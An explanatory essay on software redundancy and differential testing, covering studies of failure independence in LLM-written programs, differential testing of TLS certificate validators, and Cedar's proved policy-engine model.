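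On this reading, voting did little about the shared fault. A randomly picked program has the fault with probability 18/48, or 37.5%, and in 31% of random sets of three, at least two programs have it, which is enough to decide the vote. Voting did remove the worst program's other 10,050 failures. Among the remaining 47 programs, a single program averages about 173 failures and a set of three averages 123, a reduction of 29%. If those 47 had failed independently, voting would have left about 0.09 failures per million.

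Running more random tests would have been an easier way to eliminate the worst program. It failed on just over 1% of inputs, so it had about a 12% chance of passing all 200 tests, which it did. A test of 1,000 inputs would almost certainly have rejected it, and a test of 10,000 would also have had about a 98% chance of catching a program with the circle fault.

The same population does much better if the programs' outputs are compared instead of put to a vote. The shared fault is present in 13,236 of the 17,296 sets. In 12,420 (94%) of those, at least one member lacks the fault, so the outputs differ and a rule that stops on any disagreement would catch the error. In the other 816 sets, all members agree on the wrong answer.

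These results come from one specification and one program per combination. A second run of the same agents would give different counts. The specification was published four decades ago, so it may well be in the models' training data.

### Redundancy effectiveness

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used many more problems, 224 in all, from programming contests. Each of twelve models attempted every problem five times for each combination of five languages (Python, C++, Java, C and Rust) and three prompt styles, producing 900 programs per problem. The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed three basic tests, much as Knight and Leveson had screened their students' work.

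To measure what voting gains, they defined redundancy effectiveness. Take a set of programs for one problem and let r be the average reliability of its members, where a program counts as reliable only if it passes every test. Let v be the reliability that a majority vote actually achieves, and v_ind the reliability it would achieve if each member's failures fell on the tests at random and independently of the others'. Then

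effectiveness = (v − r) / (v_ind − r)

The effectiveness of voting is the accuracy it adds divided by the accuracy it would add if the programs failed independently. It is 1 if voting delivers the whole expected gain and 0 if it delivers none. For example, if single programs are right 80% of the time, voting would reach 90% with independent failures, and it actually reaches 84%, the effectiveness is 0.4. The ratio is unstable when the possible gain is small, so Nogueira and colleagues add up the actual and possible gains over many sets before dividing.

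Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. Effectiveness was 0.43 with three versions and 0.44 with five, so adding versions did not recover more of the lost benefit. The next table shows effectiveness by the source of the versions.

| What the versions have in common | Three versions, same | Three versions, mixed | Five versions, same | Five versions, mixed |
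|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt style | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

No combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which reached a reliability of 0.98 alone. The strongest pairing, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS, reached 0.97. Hatton asked whether several versions are better than one good one, and in this experiment the one good version was better. But a developer needs tests with known answers to find out which model is best. Without them, using a mixed set gives some protection against having picked a weak model.

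Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. Nogueira and colleagues measured the overlap of each pair with a z-statistic like the one from 1986, which averaged 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. Part of that rise occurs because there were about twice as many edge cases as ordinary tests, and for a given correlation phi, the score grows with the number of tests T, as phi·√(T−1). Based on the average number of tests of each kind, the scores correspond to a phi of roughly 0.7 on ordinary tests and 0.8 on edge cases. The correlation is therefore strong on both, and it differs less between them than the scores do.

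### Why the model matters more than the language or the prompt

Prompts that asked for an unconventional solution mostly did not produce one. On a scale of code similarity from 0 to 1, two C++ programs by the same model scored 0.76 on average, and two by different models scored 0.55. Whether the two programs came from the same style of prompt changed the similarity by only 0.02 or 0.03.

Nogueira and colleagues understood the reason better after reading roughly 650 of the partly correct programs. Models tended to repeat their own mistakes. In one group of 254 programs that ran out of time, four models had written 209 and the strongest models had written none. Another problem was to determine whether values on a grid are connected. Its 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most failed because they relied on totals such as the grid's dimensions and ignored the layout. The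 idea behind a program comes from the model, and a new prompt or language changes only how that idea is expressed.

In Littlewood and Miller's terms, using a different model can amount to using a different method, with its own difficult inputs, but changing the prompt hardly does. Some pairs of models differ much more than others. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least correlated failures and an effectiveness of 0.59 with three versions. Weak models resembled one another, and for one pair of them, voting among five versions made results worse. As the circle fault shows, mixing models from several vendors does not remove a fault if the same step is hard for all of them.

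The test conditions favored AI in one respect, since contest problems are short and have exact specifications. Other conditions were less favorable, because the study excluded problems that most programs solved, the models could not run their code, and several models were small or already old. Stronger models had more distinctive failures, so a newer selection might score higher. But the agents in the launch experiment were newer and could test their own work, and they still shared a fault.

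### Pairs of programs by people and by models

In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of programs that fail only if both members fail on the same input. Similarly, guardrails combined under a "block if any blocks" rule miss a harmful input only if all of them miss it. The study used 14 models and three old contest problems with thousands of surviving human solutions that predate language models.

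Pairs of model-written programs failed more often than they would have if their failures were independent, as did pairs of human-written programs. Pairing one human-written program with one model-written program usually worked best. On a problem about the divisibility of factorials, with programs that failed on average once in 100,000 tests, a mixed pair failed 407 times less often than a single program. Two human-written programs failed 212 times less often, and two model-written programs 119 times less often. In a few groups, mixed pairs failed even less often than independence predicts.

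Results on one of the other problems suggest why. The problem gives two numbers, i and j, and asks for the longest of certain sequences that start between them. On 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, people's programs failed about 43% of the time and programs by commercial models about 2.5% of the time. The tests covered i from 1 to 100 and j from 1 to 50, and exactly 3,725 of those pairs have i larger than j. So the human programmers had probably assumed that the smaller number comes first, and the commercial models had not. On the third problem, people's programs did better. Model-written programs failed often on almost every test, perhaps because of the output format.

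The very large improvement factors need careful interpretation because most programs in the most reliable groups never fail. Suppose that one program in a thousand is faulty and that all the faulty ones fail on the same inputs. The chance that two randomly drawn programs both fail is then a thousandth of the chance that a single program fails, even though the faulty programs always fail together. The factor describes random draws from many programs and doesn't guarantee the same improvement for the particular pair somebody has installed.

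Almeida and colleagues also found that pairs written in dissimilar languages, such as C++ and Java, were generally better than pairs written in a single language. Ron and colleagues saw no such benefit. The two results are compatible if the benefit of mixing languages depends on the fault. Moving to Python removes an integer overflow, because Python's integers do not overflow, but it does not correct a mistake in geometry.

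### Versions with a proof of equivalence

An older paper, *Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024), describes a tool that avoids misread specifications by starting from existing code instead. The tool gives a language model a C function and asks for variants that do the same thing, in C or in Go. It compiles each variant, runs the project's tests and then has a formal checker try to prove that the variant and the original give the same output for every input. It combines the variants that pass into one program that runs them all and stops if any two results differ.

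The model wrote 600 variants of 30 functions from real cryptography and multimedia libraries. Of these, 455 passed the tests, but the checker could prove only 170 equivalent. The checker could not process some of the rest. Others were wrong on inputs that the tests had missed, so passing tests is not enough reason to accept generated code.

The tool guards against compiler bugs. In three trials with known bugs in Clang, a C compiler, the combined program stopped instead of returning a wrong result, and each extra version added about the time of one more run. The tool cannot guard against mistakes in the original function, because a variant proven equivalent to that function reproduces them all. In a policy engine, it would protect the step from source code to machine code but would not test whether the engine interprets the policy correctly.

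### Policy checkers written by agents

Neither Ron and colleagues nor Nogueira and colleagues tested an enforcement layer, so applying their results to guardrails is an inference. It is fairly safe for policy engines and other checkers with exact rules, because these are ordinary programs that return yes or no. If two agents write such a checker from the same document, the two failure rates should not be multiplied to estimate how often both checkers fail. Differences in their code do not show that they fail independently. *PatchyBFT* (2026), a system that has several models rewrite parts of fault-tolerant software, accepts a new version if it is not a copy of an earlier one and compiles to a different binary. The grid programs would have passed that check even though they shared a mistake.

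Nogueira and Vieira (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, examined 86,726 generated programs that failed to compile or crashed, and observed that generated code often leaves out basic input validation. In a checker, ordinary traffic may never reveal this omission, but an attacker looks for it. If several versions of the checker share the omission, adding another version does not fix it.

Agent-written versions are more useful for finding errors before release. Hickey (2026), in *Jas*, built five versions of a drawing program from one specification with AI help, and found that the most informative differences between them came from gaps in the specification. In one case, when a user desaturated green to gray and then restored the color, two versions returned green and two returned red, because nobody had written down which was right. A second version was enough to reveal most such gaps. An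 access policy can have the same kind of gap. If a rule forbids refunds on orders "more than 90 days old", one agent may count from purchase and another from delivery, and comparing their decisions would reveal the ambiguity to the policy's owner.

*RENESIS* (2026), a circuit-design tool, applies this approach strictly. It has a reference implementation and a port, and work stops if their outputs differ by even a single byte. Its developers argue that the classic objection to N-version programming does not apply because they don't use voting to choose an output. They use separate checks, including brute-force solutions of small cases, to catch errors common to both programs. A policy engine could be checked in a similar way against a short list of requests, with amounts and dates exactly on each limit, for which a person has worked out the right answers.

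When layers run side by side, adding one that uses a different mechanism may help more than adding another model. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) compared the layers' misses on 560 agent actions that should have been blocked. The median correlation (phi) between misses was 0.43 for pairs of language-model judges and 0.014, close to independence, for pairs of one judge and a set of fixed text-matching rules. No attacker adapted to the layers in that test, and anyone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches.

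Safety engineers have been cautious about the revival. In *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, a message about Hickey's work to a system safety mailing list, Thomas (2026) recalled the explanation that programmers make the same oversights because they were taught in much the same way. He suspected that language models might have a similar weakness and wanted more research before anyone relied on the technique for safety. The circle fault, published the same month, is the kind of evidence he had in mind.

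## TLS libraries deciding which certificates to accept

TLS libraries are enforcement layers in daily use, unlike the launch programs of 1986 and 2026, which nobody depended on for protection. The libraries set up the web's encrypted connections and, at the start of each one, decide whether the other side is who it claims to be. Several teams have written such libraries from the same public standards, so researchers can compare them without commissioning new programs.

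A certificate is a file that ties a site's name to a cryptographic key, and a certificate authority (CA) signs it to vouch for this. Each TLS library trusts a list of "root" CAs, which can authorize intermediate CAs to sign certificates too. The library must therefore check a chain that leads from the site's own ("leaf") certificate up to a root. If it accepts a bad chain, an attacker who runs a Wi-Fi access point can pose as a user's bank over a connection that is still encrypted, but with the attacker's key.

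A library's checks on each chain include verifying the signatures and dates, confirming that every CA certificate permits its holder to act as a CA, and enforcing any limits a higher CA has placed on a lower one, such as which domains it may certify. The library should reject a chain that fails any check, so these rules are prone to the error masking that Bishop described.

### Certificates made from parts of other certificates

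Differential testing of these checks became widely known in 2014, when Brubaker, Jana and colleagues published *Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations*. Six of the libraries they studied came with only 9 to 64 test certificates each, which differed in just a few fields. Random bytes would have tested these libraries no more deeply than McKeeman's random characters tested compilers.

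They built test certificates, or "frankencerts", by recombining parts of 243,246 real certificates that they collected by scanning the internet. Their generator fills most fields with values from different, randomly chosen certificates. It then adds up to ten extensions, the optional fields that carry most of the restrictions, and gives a rare value the same chance as a common one. One time in 20 it flips an extension's "critical" flag, which, when set, requires a library to reject the certificate if it doesn't recognize that extension. Finally, it signs the result with the key of a test CA that all the libraries trust, so the names and signatures in the chain match and the libraries go on to the deeper checks.

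Brubaker and colleagues ran 8,127,600 frankencerts through OpenSSL, NSS, GnuTLS, CyaSSL, PolarSSL, MatrixSSL, OpenJDK and Bouncy Castle. They had planned to include cryptlib too, but found only a comment in the block of code where it should have verified the server's certificate.

The worst faults let people issue certificates they had no right to issue. Version 1 of the certificate format has no field that marks a CA, so a library must reject a version 1 intermediate unless it can confirm the CA's status some other way. MatrixSSL skipped this check for old versions. GnuTLS's developers had meant to accept old certificates only as roots, but their code turned off one setting while the function that made the decision checked another. Anyone with a valid version 1 certificate could therefore issue certificates for other people's domains that programs built on MatrixSSL, and many built on GnuTLS,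 would accept. None of the real certificates in the collection would have triggered the GnuTLS fault.

Three libraries ignored limits on the domains a certificate authority may certify. Four let a website prove its identity with a certificate meant only for signing software, so an attacker who stole a company's software-signing key could impersonate its web servers.

The researchers also compared the reasons programs gave for rejecting a certificate. When a certificate had expired and also came from an untrusted issuer, Safari and the Linux version of Chrome warned only that it had expired. Many users click through that warning, which usually means an administrator forgot to renew the certificate. In this case, they would not learn that anyone could have made it.

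### From disagreements to causes

A test like this produces far more disagreements than faults. Researchers who use the method now work through roughly these steps:

1. They generate inputs that the libraries can read but that may break deeper rules.
2. They give every library the same bytes and record its answer.
3. They map each library's own error codes to a common "accept" or "reject".
4. They group the inputs by the pattern of answers. Chen and Su, in *Guided Differential Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations* (2015), write each pattern as a row of ones and zeros, with one digit per program.
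5. They reduce an input from each group to a small example. *Chai* (Villa, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that undoes one change to a certificate at a time and leaves it undone if the pattern of answers stays the same.
6. They read the standard, and often the source code, to decide which libraries are wrong.

Brubaker and colleagues grouped their inputs by exact error code rather than by accept or reject. The next table gives their results at each level and Chen and Su's later count of accept/reject patterns.

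| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Frankencerts tested | 8,127,600 |
| Frankencerts on which libraries disagreed | 62,022 |
| Distinct combinations of error codes | 208 |
| Distinct patterns of accept and reject | 9 |
| Underlying causes | 15 |

One fault can produce many combinations of error codes, because the other random parts of a frankencert change how the remaining libraries reject it. Grouping results only by accept and reject removes most of these repeats but merges unrelated faults. For example, GnuTLS, CyaSSL and MatrixSSL were the only libraries that ignored limits on domains and the only ones that accepted unknown critical extensions, so both faults give the same pattern. Neither grouping gives the number of bugs, so someone still has to look for causes.

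A majority vote among the libraries can't reliably show which ones are correct. In one case the researchers found, a CA was allowed to issue leaf certificates but not to create further CAs, and it had issued a leaf certificate that was also a CA certificate. The standard explicitly allows this, but six of the eight libraries rejected the chain. MatrixSSL accepted it because it ignored the limit altogether, so only GnuTLS had implemented the rule correctly.

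The share of inputs that cause disagreement depends heavily on how testers generate them. Chen and Su gave certificates from several generators to the same nine programs (six libraries and three browsers).

| Source of the certificates | Number tested | Share causing disagreement | Distinct patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real certificates, unchanged | 1,006 | 0% | 0 |
| Frankencerts | 100,000 | 2.7% | 13 |
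| Random changes to real certificates | 1,006 | 23.4% | 4 |
| Changes kept only if they reach new code | 1,006 | 0.5% | 3–4 |
| Chen and Su's method | 1,006 | 10.7–28.7% | 17–28 |

The disagreement rate ranges from zero to almost 29%, even though the programs are the same in every row. The unchanged certificates caused no disagreement because their issuers were not on the test's list of trusted CAs, so every program rejected them. Random changes produced 235 disagreements, but these fell into only four patterns. A disagreement rate for TLS libraries therefore means little unless we know how the certificates were generated.

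### Searching for disagreement

In that test, more than 97% of the frankencerts caused no disagreement because every program rejected them. Many broke a basic rule, so the programs rejected them before reaching the subtler checks. Later researchers therefore replaced blind recombination with a search guided by the results of earlier inputs.

Chen and Su's method starts with a set of real certificates and repeatedly changes one at random, for example by rewriting a date or inserting another certificate into the chain. After each change, it measures how many lines of OpenSSL's code run when the whole set is processed. It keeps the change if that number stays the same or rises. If the number falls, it may still keep the change, but larger losses make this less likely. At one setting, the probability is exp(−0.033 × lines lost), or 52% for a loss of 20 lines and 37% for a loss of 30.

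This tolerance matters because the stricter method in the table's fourth row, which keeps only changes that reach new code, covered practically the same amount of OpenSSL but found at most four patterns. Reaching a line of code once does not necessarily expose a fault in it, because the outcome also depends on the values the code handles there.

About a thousand of the resulting "mucerts" produced up to 28 patterns, roughly twice the 13 that 100,000 frankencerts produced on the same programs. Eight million frankencerts produced nine patterns in an earlier test, but that test used different programs, so the threefold difference is a looser comparison. Making 100,000 frankencerts took six minutes, while making one set of mucerts took between two hours and four days.

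Chen and Su's search looks at OpenSSL alone, so it can't tell whether an input makes the libraries behave differently from one another. Petsios, Tang and colleagues built a tool around exactly that question in *NEZHA* (2017). It keeps an input for further changes if the combination of answers from all the programs is new. Their example has two programs that check a version number:

- Program A rejects odd numbers with error −1, then numbers outside 1 to 7 with error −2.
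- Program B rejects numbers outside 3 to 7 with error −2, then odd numbers with error −1.

Programs A and B both return −1 for version 7 and −2 for version 0. For version 1, A returns −1 and B returns −2. Each program has already returned its error through the same code path, so a search that keeps only inputs that execute new code would discard version 1. NEZHA keeps it because the pair of errors is new. Adding one to the version number then gives version 2, which A accepts and B rejects.

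NEZHA found 521 distinct discrepancies among six TLS libraries using 10 million inputs, 52 times as many as the frankencert generator (10) and 27 times as many as Chen and Su's tool, mucert (19). With its guidance switched off, NEZHA found none. A version guided by code coverage across all six libraries found 400, so guiding the search by differences in behavior added 30%. This is a fairer measure of the new idea than the comparisons with other tools. Mucert's 19 discrepancies also came from only 2,660 finished certificates, which took six days to make, so NEZHA's advantage over mucert is speed, not the number of discrepancies per certificate.

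These counts depend on error codes too. NEZHA counts each combination of codes separately as long as at least one library accepts and another rejects. When the researchers limited three libraries to 16 codes between them, NEZHA found no differences, partly because the limit removed the signal that guides its search. In a later test on five implementations, *Coverage-Directed Differential Testing of X.509 Certificate Validation* reports that a new tool found 71 differences, 12 times as many as frankencerts and 1.4 times as many as NEZHA. By those ratios, NEZHA found only about nine times as many as frankencerts.

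Two of the six libraries in the NEZHA test, BoringSSL and LibreSSL, began as copies of OpenSSL's code. BoringSSL differed from OpenSSL in one distinct way and LibreSSL in ten. mbed TLS (formerly PolarSSL) differed from OpenSSL in 33 ways. wolfSSL (formerly CyaSSL) has a separate code base but differed from OpenSSL in only eight ways, fewer than LibreSSL. These counts don't measure how independent two libraries are, because they partly depend on the number of error codes a library can return.

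At least one of LibreSSL's differences from other libraries arose from an attempt to follow the standard more strictly. A certificate can express a date in a short format with a two-digit year or a long format with a four-digit year, and a tag marks which one is used. LibreSSL ignored the tag and inferred the format from the date's length. As a result, it read 201201010101Z as December 1, 2020, where other libraries read January 1, 2012, and it could accept a certificate that had expired years earlier.

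### Certificate checkers in 2026

The search tools of the 2010s change certificates without regard to what the fields mean. In Chai, an AI agent proposes each change based on past vulnerabilities and the libraries' responses to its earlier attempts. An ordinary program then builds and signs the certificate, so the agent can focus on choosing which behavior to test.

Villa and colleagues used a tool called Chai to run differential tests on 13 certificate libraries. With 1,500 certificates, Chai found 147 distinct patterns of acceptance and rejection across the libraries, at a cost of about $52. MLCerts, the best earlier tool, found 73 patterns with about 500,000 certificates and cost roughly ten times as much. Chai missed 43 of those 73, so a tester has reason to run both.

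Chai was also better at finding inputs that only a few libraries accept. MLCerts mostly found even splits, which don't show which side is right. When only a small minority accepts an input, Villa and colleagues consider that a strong sign of a vulnerability in the libraries that accept it. Such cases are worth investigating, but this rule would have raised a false alarm over the leaf certificate that GnuTLS rightly accepted in 2014.

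The most serious fault was in wolfSSL, which runs on billions of devices. To check a leaf certificate's signature, wolfSSL temporarily adds each intermediate certificate supplied by the other side to its store of trusted issuers. It should then remove any intermediate that doesn't lead to a trusted root. But it used an optional identifier to find the certificate to remove, so an intermediate without that identifier stayed in the store, and wolfSSL trusted it as the leaf's issuer. An attacker could exploit this without any CA's key. The maintainers fixed it in version 5.9.2.

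Villa and colleagues then asked two coding agents to look for the flaw in wolfSSL's source code. Claude Code found it in one of 30 runs, and Codex in none of 30. Chai had found it without reading the code, because other libraries rejected a chain that wolfSSL accepted.

A person still has to review what such a search finds. Villa and colleagues sort discrepancies into vulnerabilities, violations of the standard that an ordinary attacker can't exploit, ambiguities where each library's behavior is defensible, and harmless differences. Each report to a library's maintainers took them two to five hours to prepare.

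Another approach is to specify the correct result of each test in advance. *x509-limbo*, from the security company Trail of Bits, is a collection of test cases for certificate checkers, each with a certificate chain, the roots to trust and the expected result. The company used it to test a new checker for Python and existing implementations, and summed up the outcome as "Bugs everywhere" in its slides, *Implementing X.509 Path Validation for Python* (2024).

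The developers of the programming language Go adopted the x509-limbo test suite for Go's own certificate checker after the suite's maintainers had been running it against Go for some time (Go's *crypto/internal/cryptotest*). Go's test file lists every known departure from the suite's expected results, so any new one makes the test fail (Go, 2026). According to the suite, Go accepts 48 certificate chains that it should reject and rejects four that it should accept.

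Only eight of these 52 departures carry a to-do note. The developers justify the others, and their reasons show how much judgment remains even in a detailed standard:

- Some rules would break certificates in wide use. Requiring a key identifier in every root, for instance, would invalidate several trusted roots.
- Some cases test the browser industry's rules on matters such as key strength, which Go doesn't try to enforce.
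- On one limit Go is deliberately stricter than the standard, because its developers think the official rule weakens security.
- In one case, about fractions of a second after a certificate's expiry, the suite's own description concedes that no interpretation clearly wins.

Libraries also still disagree about CA certificates in the leaf position. According to Debian's copy of *test_limbo.py*, a test file for Python's cryptography package, the internet standard implicitly permits them but the browser industry's rules do not. The Python package treats them the same way as two Rust libraries do, but differently from Go and OpenSSL.

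### Faults that libraries share

The 2014 discrepancies also show how often separately written libraries make the same mistake. Excluding differences that are harmless or open to interpretation, Brubaker and colleagues' results include ten kinds of bad certificate that at least one library wrongly accepted. Seven of the ten were accepted by at least two libraries. MatrixSSL accepted nine, GnuTLS six, CyaSSL five and PolarSSL four, while OpenSSL, NSS, OpenJDK and Bouncy Castle accepted none.

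Whether a second library would have helped CyaSSL's users therefore depended on which one they chose. GnuTLS accepted all five kinds of bad certificate that CyaSSL accepted, so requiring both libraries to approve a certificate would have caught none of them. Using PolarSSL instead of GnuTLS would have caught three of the five kinds, and using OpenSSL would have caught all five.

Eckhardt and Lee's model leaves out one cause of the overlap. Development teams that work separately can still converge because their users bring them the same inputs. GnuTLS used to check what a certificate's key was for. Several other libraries never did, so people could use certificates with the wrong setting. Some of those people sent bug reports to GnuTLS, and its developers had to remove the check for compatibility with the other libraries.

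Differential testing exposes a shared fault only if at least one library in the comparison lacks it. GnuTLS, CyaSSL and MatrixSSL accepted nine of the ten kinds of bad certificate between them, but all three accepted the same five, so comparing just these libraries would have revealed only the other four. Adding OpenSSL, which rejected those five, would have revealed all nine.

A better certificate generator can expose more faults, but it can't reveal a mistake that every library makes. In early 2014, other people found that GnuTLS treated certain errors in reading a certificate as success. Frankencert testing had missed this fault because all the frankencerts were well formed. A generator that also produced malformed certificates could have exposed it.

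Checking implementations against recorded answers can reveal mistakes they all share, which comparing them with each other would miss. Go wrongly accepts 48 chains by the x509-limbo test suite's standard. In three of them, an extension has the wrong "critical" setting, and according to Go's developers, none of the other checkers tested with x509-limbo rejects those three either. Another example is a certificate for every name under a public suffix, such as *.co.uk, which would cover the sites of many unrelated owners. Checkers are supposed to reject it, but according to a comment in Debian's copy of the Python tests, this is impractical and most implementations don't try. Go doesn't either, because its developers don't want to depend on a list of such suffixes.

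## Policy engines tested against a proved model and against each other

Recorded answers can reveal a mistake every TLS library makes, but only in cases somebody thought to write down. The AWS engineers who built Cedar, the policy language behind the refund rules in the shop example, wanted the correct answer to any request a program could generate. They wrote a second, much shorter version of the engine, proved mathematically that it has certain properties, and now compare the two every day.

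### How Cedar decides

Every Cedar rule either permits or forbids something. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, illustrate this with TinyTodo, an imaginary application for shared to-do lists. In plain words, three of its rules are:

1. Permit any user to create a list.
2. Permit a user to do anything to a list they own.
3. Forbid interns to create lists.

As with the refunds, a request is allowed only if a permit rule applies and no forbid rule does. Andrew, who is not an intern, can create a list under rule 1 and then add tasks to it under rule 2. Aaron, who is an intern, can't create a list because rule 3 overrides rule 1, and he can't read Andrew's list because no rule permits it. To decide, the engine needs the rules, the request and data such as who owns each list and who is in the interns' group.

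If Cedar's engine hits an error while evaluating a rule, for example because the rule mentions an attribute that doesn't exist, it ignores that rule. Ignoring a permit rule can cause only a false block, but ignoring a forbid rule can cause a miss. Cedar therefore has a validator, which checks rules against a schema before they are used. The schema lists the application's types of users and resources, their attributes, and the actions that apply to them. If the validator wrongly approves a faulty forbid rule, it can do as much harm as a mistake in the engine.

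### A short model of a long program

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes both versions. The production engine is written in Rust, a general-purpose programming language, and the model is written in Lean, a language that can also check mathematical proofs about programs written in it. At its core, the model allows a request if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does, and otherwise denies it. The Rust code for the same decision is much longer because it also has to be fast and give helpful error messages.

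The model has 1,673 lines and the Rust code has 15,693, about nine times as many, which the team rounds to ten. The Rust figure includes 4,114 lines for the parser, which turns the text of a rule into a structure the engine can evaluate. The parser has no model, partly because Lean lacked the necessary libraries and partly because the team wasn't sure what it could prove about one. Without the parser, the Rust code is about seven times as long as the model.

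The team proved that the model has these properties:

- It denies a request if any forbid rule applies or if no permit rule does.
- Its decision doesn't depend on the order of the rules or on repeated rules.
- It reaches the same decision if it looks only at the rules relevant to the request, a shortcut that saves the engine time.
- A rule that passes the validator never causes a type error, such as an attempt to test whether one user is less than another.
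- Every computation finishes.

The validator accounts for 4,686 of the 5,714 lines of proof. Lean takes about three minutes to check all the proofs and compile the models.

These properties rule out many misses but hardly any false blocks. A model that denied every request would satisfy all the properties about decisions. Only the model's code rules that out, and it is short enough for a person to read and compare with the documentation. The model is therefore proved only for the listed properties, and someone still has to judge whether its definition matches what Cedar's users expect.

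### Generating the schema first

Every day, a testing system generates policies, data and requests, runs both programs on them and compares the results. Each test runs for six hours, which is usually long enough for millions of inputs. The model takes a median of 6 microseconds per decision, compared with 10 for the Rust engine, so it doesn't hold up the testing. According to the Lean project, AWS releases a new version of Cedar only if its model, proofs and differential tests are up to date.

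Simple random generation would test little. If a generator creates the rules, the data and the request independently, it might produce a rule that permits access to any resource whose color is blue, together with data in which no resource has a color. Both programs would hit an error, ignore the rule and deny the request, because nothing else permits it. They would agree even if one compared strings incorrectly. The frankencerts that every TLS library rejected had the same weakness.

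Cedar's main generator therefore starts by generating a schema, which might specify that every list has an owner and that owners are users. It then creates data that fits the schema, and finally rules and requests that refer to that data. A rule that compares a list's owner with the person making the request will then have an owner to look up, so the decision depends on whether the engine does the comparison correctly.

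Rules written this way seldom cause type errors, so they leave the error-handling code largely untested. The team therefore added a looser generator that also starts from a schema but can produce conditions that mix types. The team uses both generators because the stricter one still produced more complicated conditions and found bugs faster. They had hoped that the looser one would also produce well-typed conditions and make the stricter one unnecessary, because the fuzzing tool favors inputs that execute new code.

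Full line coverage was a poor guide here, as it had been for certificates. In a typical run, 35.5% of the conditions from the stricter generator were just "true" or "false". The team wrote another generator that builds expressions of many types, such as strings and numbers, which cut that share to 9.7%.

### Where the bugs were

By 2024, the daily tests had found 21 bugs, and attempts at proofs had found four more.

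| Check | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| The engine and the model make the same decision | 6 |
| The validator and its model accept the same rules | 4 |
| Printing a rule and parsing it again gives the same rule | 6 |
| Reformatting a rule leaves it unchanged | 2 |
| Rules that pass the validator cause no type errors | 3 |
| Attempts to prove the validator correct | 4 |

Comparing the Rust code with the model revealed ten bugs. That number counts causes rather than differing inputs, so the sorting that the TLS results required had already been done. Disselkoen and colleagues blame the Rust code for two of the ten and the model for one, which wrongly rejected "::", a valid internet address. They describe the other seven only as differences. In two of these, the Rust code and the model used different names for the same function. In another, they measured string length differently. The letter "é"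 is one character but usually takes up two bytes, and nobody had settled which the function should count. The team dropped the function before releasing it.

Four of the six differences in decisions concerned internet addresses. For example, the Rust code accepted octal numbers, in which 010 means 8, but the model did not. One bug was in an outside package for reading addresses, which the team eventually replaced with its own code. A test devoted to combining several permit and forbid rules found nothing. Cedar's central logic was evidently easy to implement correctly in both versions, and the problems arose where the language handles formats defined elsewhere.

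Eleven bugs were found without a second implementation, by tests that check one program's output against a property it should always have. For example, printing a rule as text and parsing it again should return the original rule. Six of the bugs broke this property, four in the parser and two in the code that prints rules. The parser has no model to compare against, so these tests are the main way to catch its bugs.

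The team found the last four bugs, all in the validator, while building the model and its proofs. One made the validator run forever on certain inputs. Random testing had missed it because the generators were extremely unlikely to produce those inputs.

Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that their tests missed, including that one. Three needed inputs that the generators failed to produce, three involved malformed text that the generators were not designed to produce, and three were in functions that no test called. One of the nine affected the operator that checks whether a user belongs to a group, which rule 3 in the example uses.

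The two versions are also less independent than the programs the students wrote in 1986. One team maintains both and wants them to agree, so a misunderstanding within that team could easily end up in both. The proofs catch such a mistake only if it violates one of the stated properties.

### Proofs for policy analysis

AWS has also extended the method to tools that check properties of whole policies, such as whether two sets of rules always give the same decisions. These tools translate the rules into a logical formula, then use a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, to look for a request on which the two sets differ. An error in the translation can make the answer wrong. Torlak (2026) reports in *SymCert* that error handling and formula simplification caused subtle bugs during development, and that the proofs caught them.

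AWS translated the Lean code into Rust for production and kept the original as the oracle for daily differential tests. The proofs behind this framework took 505 hours and the models took 158. After that, writing and proving five analyses took one working day. Modelling also exposed gaps in specifications. Cedar's developers had to resolve ambiguities in the written proposal for dates and times before adding them to the language.

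### A backup that may be perfect

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, two complex programs fail together because a request that one gets wrong is probably difficult for the other. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, avoid this problem by pairing a complex program with a very simple one. Their work grew out of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults, and it was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

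Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a random demand. Let pB be the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The pair fails only if A and B both fail on the same demand.
2. A perfect B never fails, so the pair can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
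3. As a worst case, assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.
4. Whether B is imperfect is a fact about B as a whole and is the same for every demand. If pA and pB are known, A's failure on one demand says nothing about it.
5. The probability that the pair fails is therefore at most pA × pB.

This argument multiplies a failure rate by the probability that B contains any fault, which doesn't depend on how difficult a particular demand is. Multiplying two failure rates would repeat the mistake that the 1986 experiment exposed.

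With pA = 0.001 and pB = 0.01, the bound, pA × pB, is 0.00001. Littlewood and Rushby add a term, C, for causes that could defeat both systems, such as a misunderstood safety requirement. With C also at 0.00001, the total is 0.00002, or one failure in 50,000 demands. Reducing both pA and pB to 0.0001 would shrink the product to one in 100 million, but C would keep the total just above one in 100,000.

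An Airbus A340 incident in 2005 shows how a shared fault can disable a backup. Two engines stopped over Europe while other tanks still held plenty of fuel. The aircraft left the "healthier" of its two fuel computers in charge, but a fault prevented that computer from sending commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The backup alarm therefore depended on the same flawed judgment of whether a computer was healthy.

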